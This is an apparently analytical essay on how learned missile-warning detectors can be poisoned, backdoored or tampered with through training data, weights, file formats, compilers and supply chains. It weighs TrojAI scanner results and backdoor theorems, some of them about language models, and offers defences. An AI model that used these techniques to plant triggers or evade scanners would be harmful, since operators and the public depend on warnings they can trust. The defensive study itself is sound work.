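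If the adversary supplies every new record and the detector averages over a fixed number n, the centre shifts by D = i/n radii after i records. It moves at a steady rate, as far as the adversary likes. A detector that keeps all its old records is much harder to move because each new one counts for less, and D can be no more than ln(1 + i/n). Starting from 1,000 records, a shift of three radii takes 3,000 malicious records in the first case and about 19,100 in the second. However, keeping every record also makes the detector slow to adjust to real changes, which are the reason its operators retrain it.

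The outcome is very different if the adversary supplies only a share v of the new records. On average, its records push the centre outwards by v/n at each step. The innocent records make up the remaining share, 1 − v, and pull the centre back towards its starting point by (1 − v)D/n. The further the centre has moved, the stronger the pull. The two balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected shift can never exceed

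D = v/(1 − v)

With a 5 per cent share, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, however long the adversary continues. With a 50 per cent share, it is 0.5/0.5, or one radius.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every innocent record, even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov drop that assumption and cap the share of innocent records that the detector may reject at α. If rejections exceed the cap, the operators restore a safe version and suspend updates. The limit becomes (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)), which is about 0.063 radii when v is 5 per cent and α is 1 per cent.

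The cap would probably stop the 50 per cent attack early. If innocent records were spread evenly over a flat disc, a shift of one radius would leave about 61 per cent of them outside the accepted region, and operators would almost certainly notice that many false alarms. But real drift can also trigger the cap, and an adversary that only wanted to keep the detector out of date could trigger it deliberately.

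Kloft and Laskov also tried the attack on real web traffic, with the adversary supplying all the new records. The detector accepted test attacks from 20 classes after the adversary replaced at most 35 per cent of the 250 training records.

For a warning detector, the formula's limit depends on which records v describes. All launches together make up 0.2 per cent of the example training set, so no state could move the overall centre very far. But a detector that has to recognise one particular missile needs records of that missile's flights, and the state that builds it may produce all of them. Its share of the relevant records is then 100 per cent, and the formula sets no limit. The figures do not carry over exactly to a multilayer network, which works differently from a centroid detector, but the problem of relying on a single supplier does.

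### A limit on learning from successive updates

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a long series of updates instead of a single centre. Batches of data arrive one after another, and the training program no longer has access to the earlier batches. At update t it chooses the weights w that minimise

Lₜ(w) + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁)

where Lₜ is the average loss on the new batch and wₜ₋₁ are the previous weights. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The matrix Hₜ, which the defender chooses, sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. Adding a penalty of this kind to training is called regularisation.

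Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, magnitude and shift. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total number, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number. It is unbounded if the permitted size of the changes grows at least as fast as the number of batches. It is shifted if the changes push the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero. A defence succeeds if the detector's excess error provably shrinks to zero as updates accumulate.

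| Frequency | Magnitude | Shift | Can the defender guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by checking each update against the one before |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, with a suitable penalty |

The two negative results make up their Theorem 3.1. The proof uses a detector that has to learn a single number. Let mₜ be its expected error after update t, and let c be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the penalty holds the detector to its old value. If the adversary adds the same amount, Δ, to every batch, then

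mₜ = c mₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)Δ

and after T updates the error is Δ + cᵀ(m₀ − Δ), where cᵀ means c multiplied by itself T times.

Suppose the true value is 10, the detector starts at 0 and the adversary adds 2 each time. With c = 0.5, the detector's expected value after ten updates is 11.99, almost exactly the false value of 12. With c = 0.99, it is only 1.15. The stronger penalty blocks most of the false information, but it would block correct information too, since without an adversary the detector would reach only 0.96. Varying c between updates does not help, because either the starting error never fully disappears or the adversary's error eventually replaces it.

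No penalty can solve this because the poisoned data looks exactly like honest data from a world in which the true value is 12. The training program receives the same numbers whether a missile's plume has really become brighter or a state has made it brighter for its tests. The adversary in this proof does not need to know the detector's weights, although Hu and Duan's general model assumes that it knows them.

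With non-shifted attacks, the false changes tend to cancel out over many batches. The adversary can prevent this only by making them larger and larger, which explains the other negative result.

The theorem establishes that there are problems on which every method of this type fails, not that every detector will fail. In the worked example the final error is no larger than Δ, so an adversary gains only as much as it can alter its missile's appearance while keeping the missile able to fly. The theorem also covers only methods that rely on the new batch and the old weights. Operators who keep the whole archive can compare this year's flights with those of five years ago, which makes a slow shift easier to see, though they still would not know the reason for it.

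### The attacks that a defender can handle

If only a few batches are bad, the defender can try to find and reject them. An unusually large change in the weights can mean that a bad batch has damaged the detector or that a good batch is correcting earlier damage, so the defender cannot identify bad batches by the size of the change alone. Hu and Duan address this with task-to-task verification, in which a "task" is one batch and its update.

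The method combines the last two weight changes, wₜ − wₜ₋₁ and wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂, into a score that cancels the influence of everything earlier, so it depends mainly on the last two batches. If the score is much higher than the recent average, the program discards both updates and restores the weights wₜ₋₂, because the score doesn't identify which update was bad.

Hu and Duan tested this on two sets of images, each divided into 100 batches, 10 of which were poisoned. The score rose sharply during the attacks, and the method identified every attack on both sets. On one set, accuracy stayed nearly steady during the attacks, so engineers watching accuracy alone would have had little warning. Mixing clean stored examples into each update also protected against these attacks better than an ordinary penalty did. This protection depends on the stored examples staying clean, which they did not in Ariffin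 and colleagues' replay-buffer experiment.

When attacks are frequent, non-shifted and limited in size, rejecting batches would leave almost no data to learn from. The defence is instead to strengthen the penalty in the directions where false data would do the most damage. The detector then learns from every batch but reacts less to the features the adversary would most like to disturb.

The assumptions behind the guarantees fit a warning detector poorly. Hu and Duan prove the guarantees for a linear model in which the adversary changes only the labels, but a state that shapes its tests changes the readings, and someone else assigns the labels. The proofs also assume that the true relationship between readings and labels stays the same. In missile warning it changes whenever a new weapon appears, and the first flights of a new missile, even if tested with no intent to deceive, could easily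 raise the score enough for the program to discard them. With quarterly updates, the operators would lose half a year of data.

Infrequent retraining weakens the guarantee further. The bound on the final error is proportional to the square of the number of poisoned updates divided by the total number of updates, so four poisoned updates require 16 times as many total updates as one does to reach the same bound. A detector retrained every quarter has had only 40 updates after ten years. A state that tests a missile every quarter and shapes each test is carrying out a frequent, shifted attack, for which there is no guarantee.

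Quarterly retraining gives people time to examine each update before it enters service, an advantage that the theory leaves out. In that examination, they can use evidence that was never in the training data.

### What outside evidence, simulation and smaller steps would cost

Of the usual remedies, only intelligence from other sources could reveal why a state's tests have changed. Confirming that a launch took place is enough against an intruder who alters labels, but when a state shapes its own tests, analysts have to find out whether the missile flew as it would in war. Dual phenomenology gives no protection here, because the radar and the satellite both accurately record the same staged flight. Analysts would need to know about the missile's design or the purpose of the test, perhaps from intercepted communications or a human source.

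Such information is scarce and often arrives late. Operators who wait for it before using a new record leave the detector untrained on the new missile, while those who don't wait may train on staged data for several quarters. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to add their findings to a training archive that many engineers and contractors can read, because the findings could expose the source.

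Physics-based simulation reduces the share of the data that a foreign state produces. Engineers can use the motor's thrust, the fuel, the altitude and the viewing angle to calculate how a plume should look, then train on the results. If they add 400 simulated launches to 40 observed launches of a missile, the state's share of that missile's records falls from 100 per cent to about 9 per cent. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, the state can then shift a centroid detector's centre by at most 40/400, or 0.1 radii.

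If the 40 flights were genuine and the simulation was wrong, the same 0.1 radii would limit what the detector could learn from them. The simulation's accuracy depends on facts about a foreign missile that the engineers may know mainly from watching its tests. If they adjust the simulation to match staged flights, they reproduce the deception 400 times. Even an accurate model of the plume may leave out quirks of the real sensor, and a detector can learn to rely on the difference between simulated and real data. Simulation is most useful for missiles whose design analysts already know from other evidence, and least useful for new ones.

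A limit on how far one update may move the weights is easy to enforce, since a program can measure the movement and reject any update that exceeds the limit. This would stop a sudden attack, but it would mainly delay gradual poisoning, which works in small steps, and it would delay legitimate learning by the same amount. If recognising a new missile required ten units of movement and the limit were one unit per quarter, the detector would need two and a half years to learn it. The amount of movement is also a crude measure of harm, because a small change in the weights can reverse the detector's decision on a rare missile whose score is close to the threshold.

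A second limit, on the detector's total change from an older reference version, would catch a slow shift that passed every quarterly check. Ordinary drift would eventually reach that limit too. Freezing the detector at that point would keep out both staged data and genuine new data, so analysts would have to decide which they had before the next update.

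## Altered weights and hidden triggers

An adversary who falsifies records or stages missile tests relies on training to turn those misleading examples into flawed weights. Someone who runs the training, or who can access the trained model afterwards, can change the detector directly, for example by planting a backdoor.

### Ways to change the artifact

The weights are the obvious target. An attacker can train the finished detector a little further on chosen examples, or calculate new values for a small group of weights and overwrite the old ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing method called BadEdit that needed only 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each. In many tests on two language models, the attack worked nearly every time the trigger appeared, and normal performance hardly fell. A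 warning detector is a very different network, but an attacker who has the trained detector may need little data and no access to the training archive.

An attacker can also change the network's structure, for example by replacing a standard mathematical step with one that treats certain inputs differently. Further training adjusts only the weights, so it may leave such a change in place. TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, excluded these attacks because a buyer can compare a delivered network with the well-known published design. Reviewers of a custom-built detector would need an approved design to compare it with.

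Opening a file in some formats can run a program on the computer. The best-known of these formats is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and one of those instructions can call other functions on the computer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) demonstrates this with a saved model that lists the files in the current folder as soon as someone loads it. A hostile file could instead alter the detector in memory, after the file had passed inspection.

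Civilian users face this danger. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), investigators have found numerous malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. The site scans files in the pickle format against lists of allowed and forbidden instructions, but such lists are always incomplete. Other formats also pose a risk. *Models Are Codes* (2024) cites a warning that Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras library for building networks, let a saved model carry arbitrary code.

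A safer format called safetensors stores arrays of numbers with a short description of each, and nothing for the computer to execute. Loading such a file can't start a hidden program unless the loading software has a flaw. *PickleBall* (2025) cites an outside security review of that software from 2023. But the format doesn't limit what the numbers make the network do, so a file can still contain backdoored weights. The format also leaves out the network's structure, which engineers have to supply as separate code. Someone also has to convert older files to safetensors, and attackers could subvert that step. *PickleBall* cites a report on hijacking this conversion at Hugging Face.

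The weights can still be altered after they are loaded into the computer's memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping a single bit can change a weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, claimed the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware. They said that earlier work had simulated the bit flips in software, often unrealistically.

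*ROBBIN* (2026) notes that these attacks evade any inspection of the training data or the model and leave no forensic traces. A signature on the file would not reveal them either. However, memory chips vary, so an attacker cannot be sure that a particular computer will produce the necessary flips. The attacker must also run software on the warning computer, and an intruder with that much access probably has easier options. Operators can guard against both the flips and these easier options by regularly comparing the weights in memory with the approved file, provided the intruder cannot also alter the comparison program.

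### What a backdoor would do to a warning

A backdoor designed to hide launches would make the detector classify a real missile as harmless whenever the trigger was present. The adversary chooses when to fire and has some influence over what the satellites record, so it may be able to produce the trigger. If the same weights process every satellite's data, one backdoor could affect all of them, leaving only the radars to detect the missile.

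The trigger would have to work almost every time. If an adversary launches ten missiles and the trigger works on each independently with a probability of one half, the detector has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of missing all ten. To hide all ten with 90 per cent probability, the trigger would have to work about 99 per cent of the time.

An adversary that wants the detector to report a launch that never happened needs to succeed only once, so it could use an unreliable trigger if it could keep trying. But it would have to produce the trigger in view of a satellite without firing a missile, and each false report would leave a recording that investigators could use to work out the trigger.

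A backdoor can also be limited to one class of input, as many of the triggers in TrojAI were. During training, the evaluators put the same pattern on other classes and taught the network to classify those correctly. A backdoor built this way in a warning detector might respond to only one missile type, and a tester who tried the pattern on another type would see nothing unusual.

### Getting the trigger to the sensor

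In most image experiments, researchers add the trigger to a stored picture, where they control every pixel. An adversary facing an infrared satellite has to produce the trigger physically, from thousands of kilometres away. A plume's readings vary with the viewing angle, the altitude and the clouds beneath it, and the sensor adds noise. Software then typically subtracts the background and rescales the readings before they reach the detector. Any of these steps can erase a faint or finely detailed pattern.

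TrojAI gives some support for this. One of its teams blurred images before classifying them, because triggers are often fine details that blurring removes. Other researchers have designed triggers made of broad, gradual changes, and blurring would presumably work less well against those. Reese and colleagues note that attacks on object detectors mostly use patches, since an attacker can attach a patch to a real object but cannot easily change the whole scene.

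The programme also tested triggers that consisted of movement. In a simulation, a wheeled robot used laser range-finding to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered around it. The evaluators planted a backdoor that made the robot pursue the obstacle when those objects moved in a set formation, such as flanking it. A trigger can therefore be an event that a sensor measures over time, without anyone editing the data. But the simulated sensor reported each type of object on a separate channel, which is a much cleaner signal than a hot spot against cloud. TrojAI's tasks did not include missile warning, so its results don't show how often a trigger would work if an infrared satellite had to detect it.

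According to IARPA's summary of the programme (2024), a trigger can be something that exists naturally but is present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the system. The adversary may therefore not need to create an unusual pattern, and a filter that looked for strange readings would not catch the trigger. However, it is difficult for the adversary to find a natural feature that it controls and that does not also appear in the engineers' tests.

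A trigger that has to survive noise and distortion must work in many slightly different forms, so the backdoored detector behaves wrongly on more inputs. According to an analysis by TrojAI's Indiana University team, this increases the difference between a backdoored network and a clean one, which determines how easily a defender can detect the backdoor. The triggers that could plausibly reach a satellite are therefore likely to be among the easier ones to find.

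The adversary could avoid these physical difficulties by inserting the trigger into the data after it reaches the ground. But that would require a second intrusion, at the moment of the attack, into the network that carries the readings. An intruder with that access might simply delete the readings instead.

### What a perfect test score rules out

If the detector errs on a share p of inputs like those in its test set, the chance that it passes n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

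p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Zero failures in 10,000 tests therefore bounds the error rate at about 0.03 per cent. That is still a weak guarantee against false warnings, because an error rate of 0.03 per cent on 1,000,000 harmless records a quarter would produce 300 false reports. The bound is looser for launches because there are fewer tests. If the detector missed none of the 400 launches set aside in the earlier example, the bound would be about 0.75 per cent.

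The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 records come from 100 events, with 100 similar readings from each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and the bound would then be about 3 per cent.

Even a properly run test gives no bound for inputs that contain a trigger. Let a be the detector's error rate on ordinary inputs, b its error rate on inputs with the trigger, and q the share of inputs that contain it. The overall error rate is

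(1 − q)a + qb

A detector with a hidden trigger could have an error rate of 0.03 per cent on records without the trigger and 100 per cent on records with it. Test results would depend almost entirely on the first rate, because the trigger would rarely appear in test records. If it occurred by chance in one ordinary record in a billion, 10,000 tests would have about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. In an attack, the adversary would put the trigger on every missile, so the error rate would be 100 per cent.

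*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank can check average accuracy with a small random sample, but random checks miss rare inputs that somebody has engineered.

Engineers can add suspected triggers to the tests, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. If a trigger is a pattern across 40 readings, each either raised or left alone, there are about a trillion possible patterns. If the trigger were noise-resistant, the detector would also respond to many similar patterns, which would shorten the search, but testers would still need a way to decide where to look.

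### How well scanners find backdoors

TrojAI tested programs that try to detect backdoored networks. Its evaluators built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from reading street signs to spotting malicious software. Competing teams wrote scanners, and the evaluators ran them on networks the teams had never received. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

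Researchers relied mainly on two methods to detect backdoors. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that makes the network give one particular wrong answer on many inputs. If the search finds a change that works unusually well, the network probably has a backdoor. Weight analysis calculates statistics from the network's weights, such as their averages and extremes, without running the network. A classifier then compares these statistics with those of networks known to be clean or backdoored.

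| Task | Trigger reconstruction (AUC) | Weight analysis, one team (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Simulated navigation | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Malicious software and network traffic | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Language tasks, before large language models | 0.75–0.95 | 0.95 |

On image classification, trigger reconstruction scored between 0.61 and 0.93, depending on the team and the round. These ranges may overstate how well the method works, because Reese and colleagues say it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and presumably not in the others. The score of 0.71 came from small networks that sorted botnet traffic from ordinary traffic. The evaluators had poisoned these networks with correctly labelled records, which an insider might also add to a warning archive.

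Other scanners used a network's internal activity while it processed an input. Simple classifiers applied to this activity could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, usually best in the early to middle layers. Their success depended heavily on how the evaluators had trained the backdoor.

Scanners often did worse on networks unlike those their developers had prepared for. In the image rounds of 2020 and 2021, the evaluators ran each team's scanners on networks from the other rounds. One team's scanners did well on the December 2020 networks but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's scanners generalized better with each round, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

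The evaluators also tried backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the official tests. For networks that answered questions about a text, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, the top four scanners all scored 1.00 when every trigger succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, a very small sample, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An adversary trying to hide a whole salvo would need a strong trigger, so weak backdoors matter more for attacks that invent launches.

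False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Clean networks can learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a scanner may flag these "natural Trojans" as sabotage. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored updates and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. With four updates a year, it would flag a clean update about once every two and a half years, which operators could tolerate. But if only one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine, and staff might come to dismiss every alarm as another shortcut. It would be better to investigate the shortcuts too, since an adversary could exploit one without altering the artifact.

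Some of the programme's findings are encouraging for warning detectors. Backdoors were easier to find in small networks than in large ones, especially large ones doing a simple task, because a backdoor can blend in among spare weights. Engineers can therefore make scanning easier by choosing the smallest network that does the job. Scanning was also much easier when the evaluators had made a network by further training a known clean one, because a scanner could examine only the difference between the two. Quarterly updates that start from the previous quarter's weights would allow this comparison, but it would not expose a backdoor that was already in the previous version.

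However, weight analysis needs many example networks. TrojAI supplied more than a thousand for some tasks and only a few dozen for others. The operators of a warning system would have to train their own examples, including some with backdoors, and their scanner would be trained only on the kinds of backdoors they had thought of.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient scanner will find, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their two kinds of result differ in what the defender is allowed to examine.

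In the first case, the defender can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer can then backdoor any classifier with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether small details of an input form a valid signature and, if they do, gives the answer the trainer wants. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree is as hard as forging a signature. This guarantee does not extend to a reviewer who can inspect the classifier's weights and structure.

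The second kind of result covers a defender with full access to the weights and the training data. The proof applies to two simple types of classifier. One, called random Fourier features, passes the input through a large set of randomly chosen waves and fits a simple formula to the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure on honest data, but draws the supposedly random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the defender would have to solve problems about high-dimensional grids, known as lattices, for the Fourier classifier, and a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis for the network.

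The full-access proof does not cover modern detectors, which have many layers that are all adjusted in training. The theorem also does not make existing attacks undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues say that known defences would probably expose backdoors planted through poisoned data. TrojAI's high scores are therefore compatible with the theorem, which rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, including those designed by a cryptographer.

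Physical noise also limits how far the theorem applies to warning sensors. In both constructions, the adversary makes a small, precise change to the input, such as adjusting the last digits of a loan request in the bank example. A missile plume cannot deliver a digital signature through a noisy infrared sensor, because one wrong bit makes the signature invalid. To use the signature-based backdoor, the adversary would need access to the data on the ground. Signature-based backdoors can, however, survive further training.

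Kaneko's more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), concerns adversaries who can corrupt only training data. It studies the rule that determines which inputs count as triggers. The proof rests on the fact that a training program that can install this rule in a network from a set of labelled examples is itself a method for learning the rule. A defender with an equal number of labelled examples can run the same program and recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

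In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko compared two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the easy rule, but both stayed at chance with the hard one.

This puts an intruder who can only tamper with the archive at a disadvantage compared with a dishonest trainer, who can also choose the random numbers or edit the weights. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a warning system's operators may have none until an attack. The proof also concerns recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

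### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, engineers might try to remove any hidden trigger from every update. TrojAI scored how well such removal works using a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the proportion by which the trigger's success rate falls by the share of normal accuracy that remains. A method that reduced a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and kept 90 per cent of the normal accuracy would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

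The best image method in the report compared a network's internal activity on each new input with its activity on 300 reference images and corrected suspicious differences. It scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). Pruning, which removes some of the weights, scored only 0.52 and left clean networks 51 per cent accurate. On large language models, the best of the competing methods also scored about 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. In a warning detector, even a small loss of accuracy could affect the detection of missiles, which are so rare that the loss would be hard to measure.

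*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers proofs for some special cases. It illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers that wrap round like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out. The answer depends on three calls, each with a 15 per cent chance of error, so it is right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

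This approach can defeat a backdoor because the user submits only random inputs, on which the program is usually right, and never the input that the attacker prepared. It relies on the known structure of addition, which connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. The proofs for learned models similarly require the true labels to follow, at least approximately, a linear formula, a polynomial or a simple logical rule such as a short decision tree. The labels in launch detection probably do not follow such a rule, and if they did, engineers could build a detector simple enough to inspect.

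Randomised smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which protects against small disturbances. But as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for the whole neighbourhood of an input, so that every noisy copy gives the same wrong result. A trigger built to work despite a satellite's own noise would probably work despite smoothing too.

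A simpler remedy for a small detector is to discard the suspect weights and retrain from random ones that the engineers generate themselves. This removes any edits to the old model and any backdoor that entered through the old weights or random numbers. It does not remove poisoned records still in the archive.

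## Corrupted libraries, build tools and sensor parts

Retraining from fresh random weights removes a backdoor only if the training software is itself uncorrupted. The engineers who train a warning detector get most of that software, and almost always the sensor chips that produce its data, from suppliers, who have suppliers of their own.

In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), updated their joint guidance on this problem. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, hardware and infrastructure, and third-party services.

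### From open-source package to operational program

A typical training program is written in Python and calls a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, a library that does a neural network's calculations and adjusts its weights. The framework depends on dozens of smaller packages that read files, compress data or handle tables of numbers, and volunteers maintain many of them. After training, a model compiler translates the network into instructions for the processor it will run on, merging and reordering steps to save time. An ordinary compiler builds the operational program that feeds sensor readings to the network and passes on its reports. Anyone who controls the framework, one of the packages or either compiler can change the detector without altering the archive.

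Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading a program's source code is not enough to rule out sabotage. A compiler turns source code into machine code, which is much harder for people to read. Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into any new compiler it built. He could then delete the changes from the source, and each later compiler would still contain them because the compiler that built it did. Thompson said he had first read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system.

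David Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler carries the same sabotage. The test requires a process that gives identical output each time, and training often doesn't.

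A learned detector that labels the training records for its successor can pass on its faults, roughly as Thompson's compiler did, even if every program in the chain is clean by then.

### Backdoors added during training or compilation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied Thompson's argument to machine learning in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021). Their attacker alters only the code that calculates the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. During training, the altered code copies some records, adds a trigger to the copies and penalises the network unless it gives the attacker's chosen answer for them. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the data, the weights or the result. The copies exist only in memory, so a check of the archive would find every record and label unaltered.

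In the researchers' tests on images and text, the networks learned the backdoor with little loss of normal accuracy. The researchers could add a further penalty that helped the network evade some of the detection methods of the time. As a defence, they proposed comparing the calculations performed during training with a trusted record of what those calculations should be. Because the backdoor ends up in the weights, a scanner of the kind that TrojAI tested might still find it.

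That chance disappears if the model compiler adds the backdoor. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *ImpNet* (2022) with a compiler that inserted steps into the finished program. These steps looked for a trigger and overrode the network's answer when they found it. The data, the training code and the weights were clean. Testers would be very unlikely to find the trigger by chance because it was long and effectively random. As with the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, an adversary would probably have to insert such an exact trigger into the data on the ground.

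Compiling a network can activate a hidden backdoor even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers reorder arithmetic, which changes the rounding and slightly shifts the network's scores. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues exploited this to build networks that behaved normally until unmodified compilers processed them, and had a working backdoor afterwards.

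Engineers should therefore test the compiled detector on the processor it will use in service, as well as the version that came out of training. Comparing the two versions' scores on the same records takes little effort and will expose crude changes, but it will miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the records. Compiling the detector with two unrelated compilers and running both copies in service would be a stronger check. If only one compiler had added a backdoor, the copies' scores would differ when the trigger arrived, and operators would at least know that something was wrong.

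### Real compromises, and whether isolation would have stopped them

Attackers have entered the software supply chain at several of these links.

| Compromise | Entry point | Time from release to discovery | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion (2020) | The company's build system, which produced a signed update | Almost nine months | FireEye, a security firm, was investigating a theft from its own network |
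| PyTorch nightly version (2022) | A rogue package with the same name as one that PyTorch needed | Five days | PyTorch's maintainers learned of the package but gave few details |
| XZ Utils (2024) | A maintainer who had spent about two years gaining trust | Five weeks | An engineer looked into logins that took half a second too long |
| Ultralytics (2024) | The project's automated build process | About 12 hours | Users noticed that the package differed from the published source |
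| tj-actions (2025) | A stolen access token for a widely used build tool | About a day | Monitoring software flagged an unexpected network connection |

Two attacks involved software that can be used to build learned detectors. A rogue package for PyTorch, one of the main training frameworks, stole files such as login keys. An altered package from Ultralytics, which publishes software that finds objects in images, mined cryptocurrency. Neither is known to have changed anyone's model weights. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole publishing credentials from JavaScript developers and used them to infect hundreds of packages.

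An isolated military network still imports software, through an approved mirror or on physical media, so an infected package can get in if someone copies it before anyone discovers the infection. Of the five, the SolarWinds backdoor was the most likely to get in this way. The product's maker had signed the update, government agencies used the product, and the backdoor stayed hidden long enough for even a slow approval process to pass it. The XZ Utils backdoor had reached only test and development versions of Linux. If the engineer had ignored the half-second delay, it would probably have entered stable versions, and closed networks would have imported it with their next system upgrade.

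The compromised PyTorch and Ultralytics packages would have reached a closed network only if somebody had copied them within days or hours of their release. The tj-actions attack printed passwords and keys in build logs, many of which were public. It would have achieved little on a closed network unless the attacker had someone there to read the logs.

A rule that held every new package for 90 days before import would have kept out all of these except SolarWinds. It would also have delayed security fixes, so operators would need an exception for urgent ones, which an attacker could exploit by disguising a bad package as an urgent fix. Waiting also works only if someone outside finds the fault. Thousands of users will eventually notice a slow login or a cryptocurrency miner, but not a change that does nothing until the software trains on infrared readings of missiles.

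Most of the malicious code in the table would have been of little use to attackers once it was inside a closed network. The SolarWinds backdoor received commands over the internet, and the one in XZ Utils required an attacker to connect. A backdoor in a warning detector needs no such connection, because the trigger can arrive in the satellite's data. Isolating a network therefore protects a detector less well than it protects secrets.

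An intruder with permission to change files in a public model repository such as Hugging Face could also replace a model's weights there. A military team that started from that model would carry the altered weights into its own network. Training the detector from random weights would avoid this.

### Sensors that mislead the detector twice

An infrared satellite forms its picture on an array of small detectors, one for each pixel. They never respond identically, so software corrects every pixel with two stored numbers:

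corrected reading = gain × raw reading + offset

The calibration file holds these numbers, usually with a list of faulty pixels. The software replaces each faulty pixel's reading with an average of the neighbouring ones. If a pixel's gain is wrong, everything it records looks too dim or too bright. Like a table of weights, the file is hard to check for tampering because no single number in it looks suspicious.

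Firmware, the software built into the sensor's electronics, acts before the calibration step. It controls exposure and timing, and may decide which readings to transmit, since a satellite can't always send everything. If altered firmware discards a reading, the ground station never receives it. Comparing the archive with the original satellite recordings is a good check against an insider who edits records, but it wouldn't reveal this loss, because the reading is missing from both.

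In *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, Eggers and Sample (2020) warned that incorrect training data can produce an inaccurate model and that corrupt data during operation can skew its results over time. A biased sensor can cause both problems.

Suppose a simple detector reports a launch whenever peak brightness reaches 100 units, and 40 launches of one missile have peaks spread evenly between 100 and 140. A corrupted calibration file then multiplies every reading by 0.9. Launches with a true peak below about 111 now produce readings below 100, so the detector misses about 11 of the 40.

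The dimmed readings then become training data. If the detector's own reports supply the labels, 11 launches are archived as non-launches, and retraining reinforces the mistake. If radar tracks supply the right labels, retraining lowers the threshold to 90, and the detector works again while the calibration is wrong. Once engineers repair the file, harmless events that peak between 90 and 100 units cause false warnings until the next update.

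Operators can limit this damage by storing the raw readings with the version of the calibration file applied to them. Once they find the fault, they can recalculate the whole archive before retraining. This does not help if the bias comes from the array or its firmware, because the raw readings are then wrong too.

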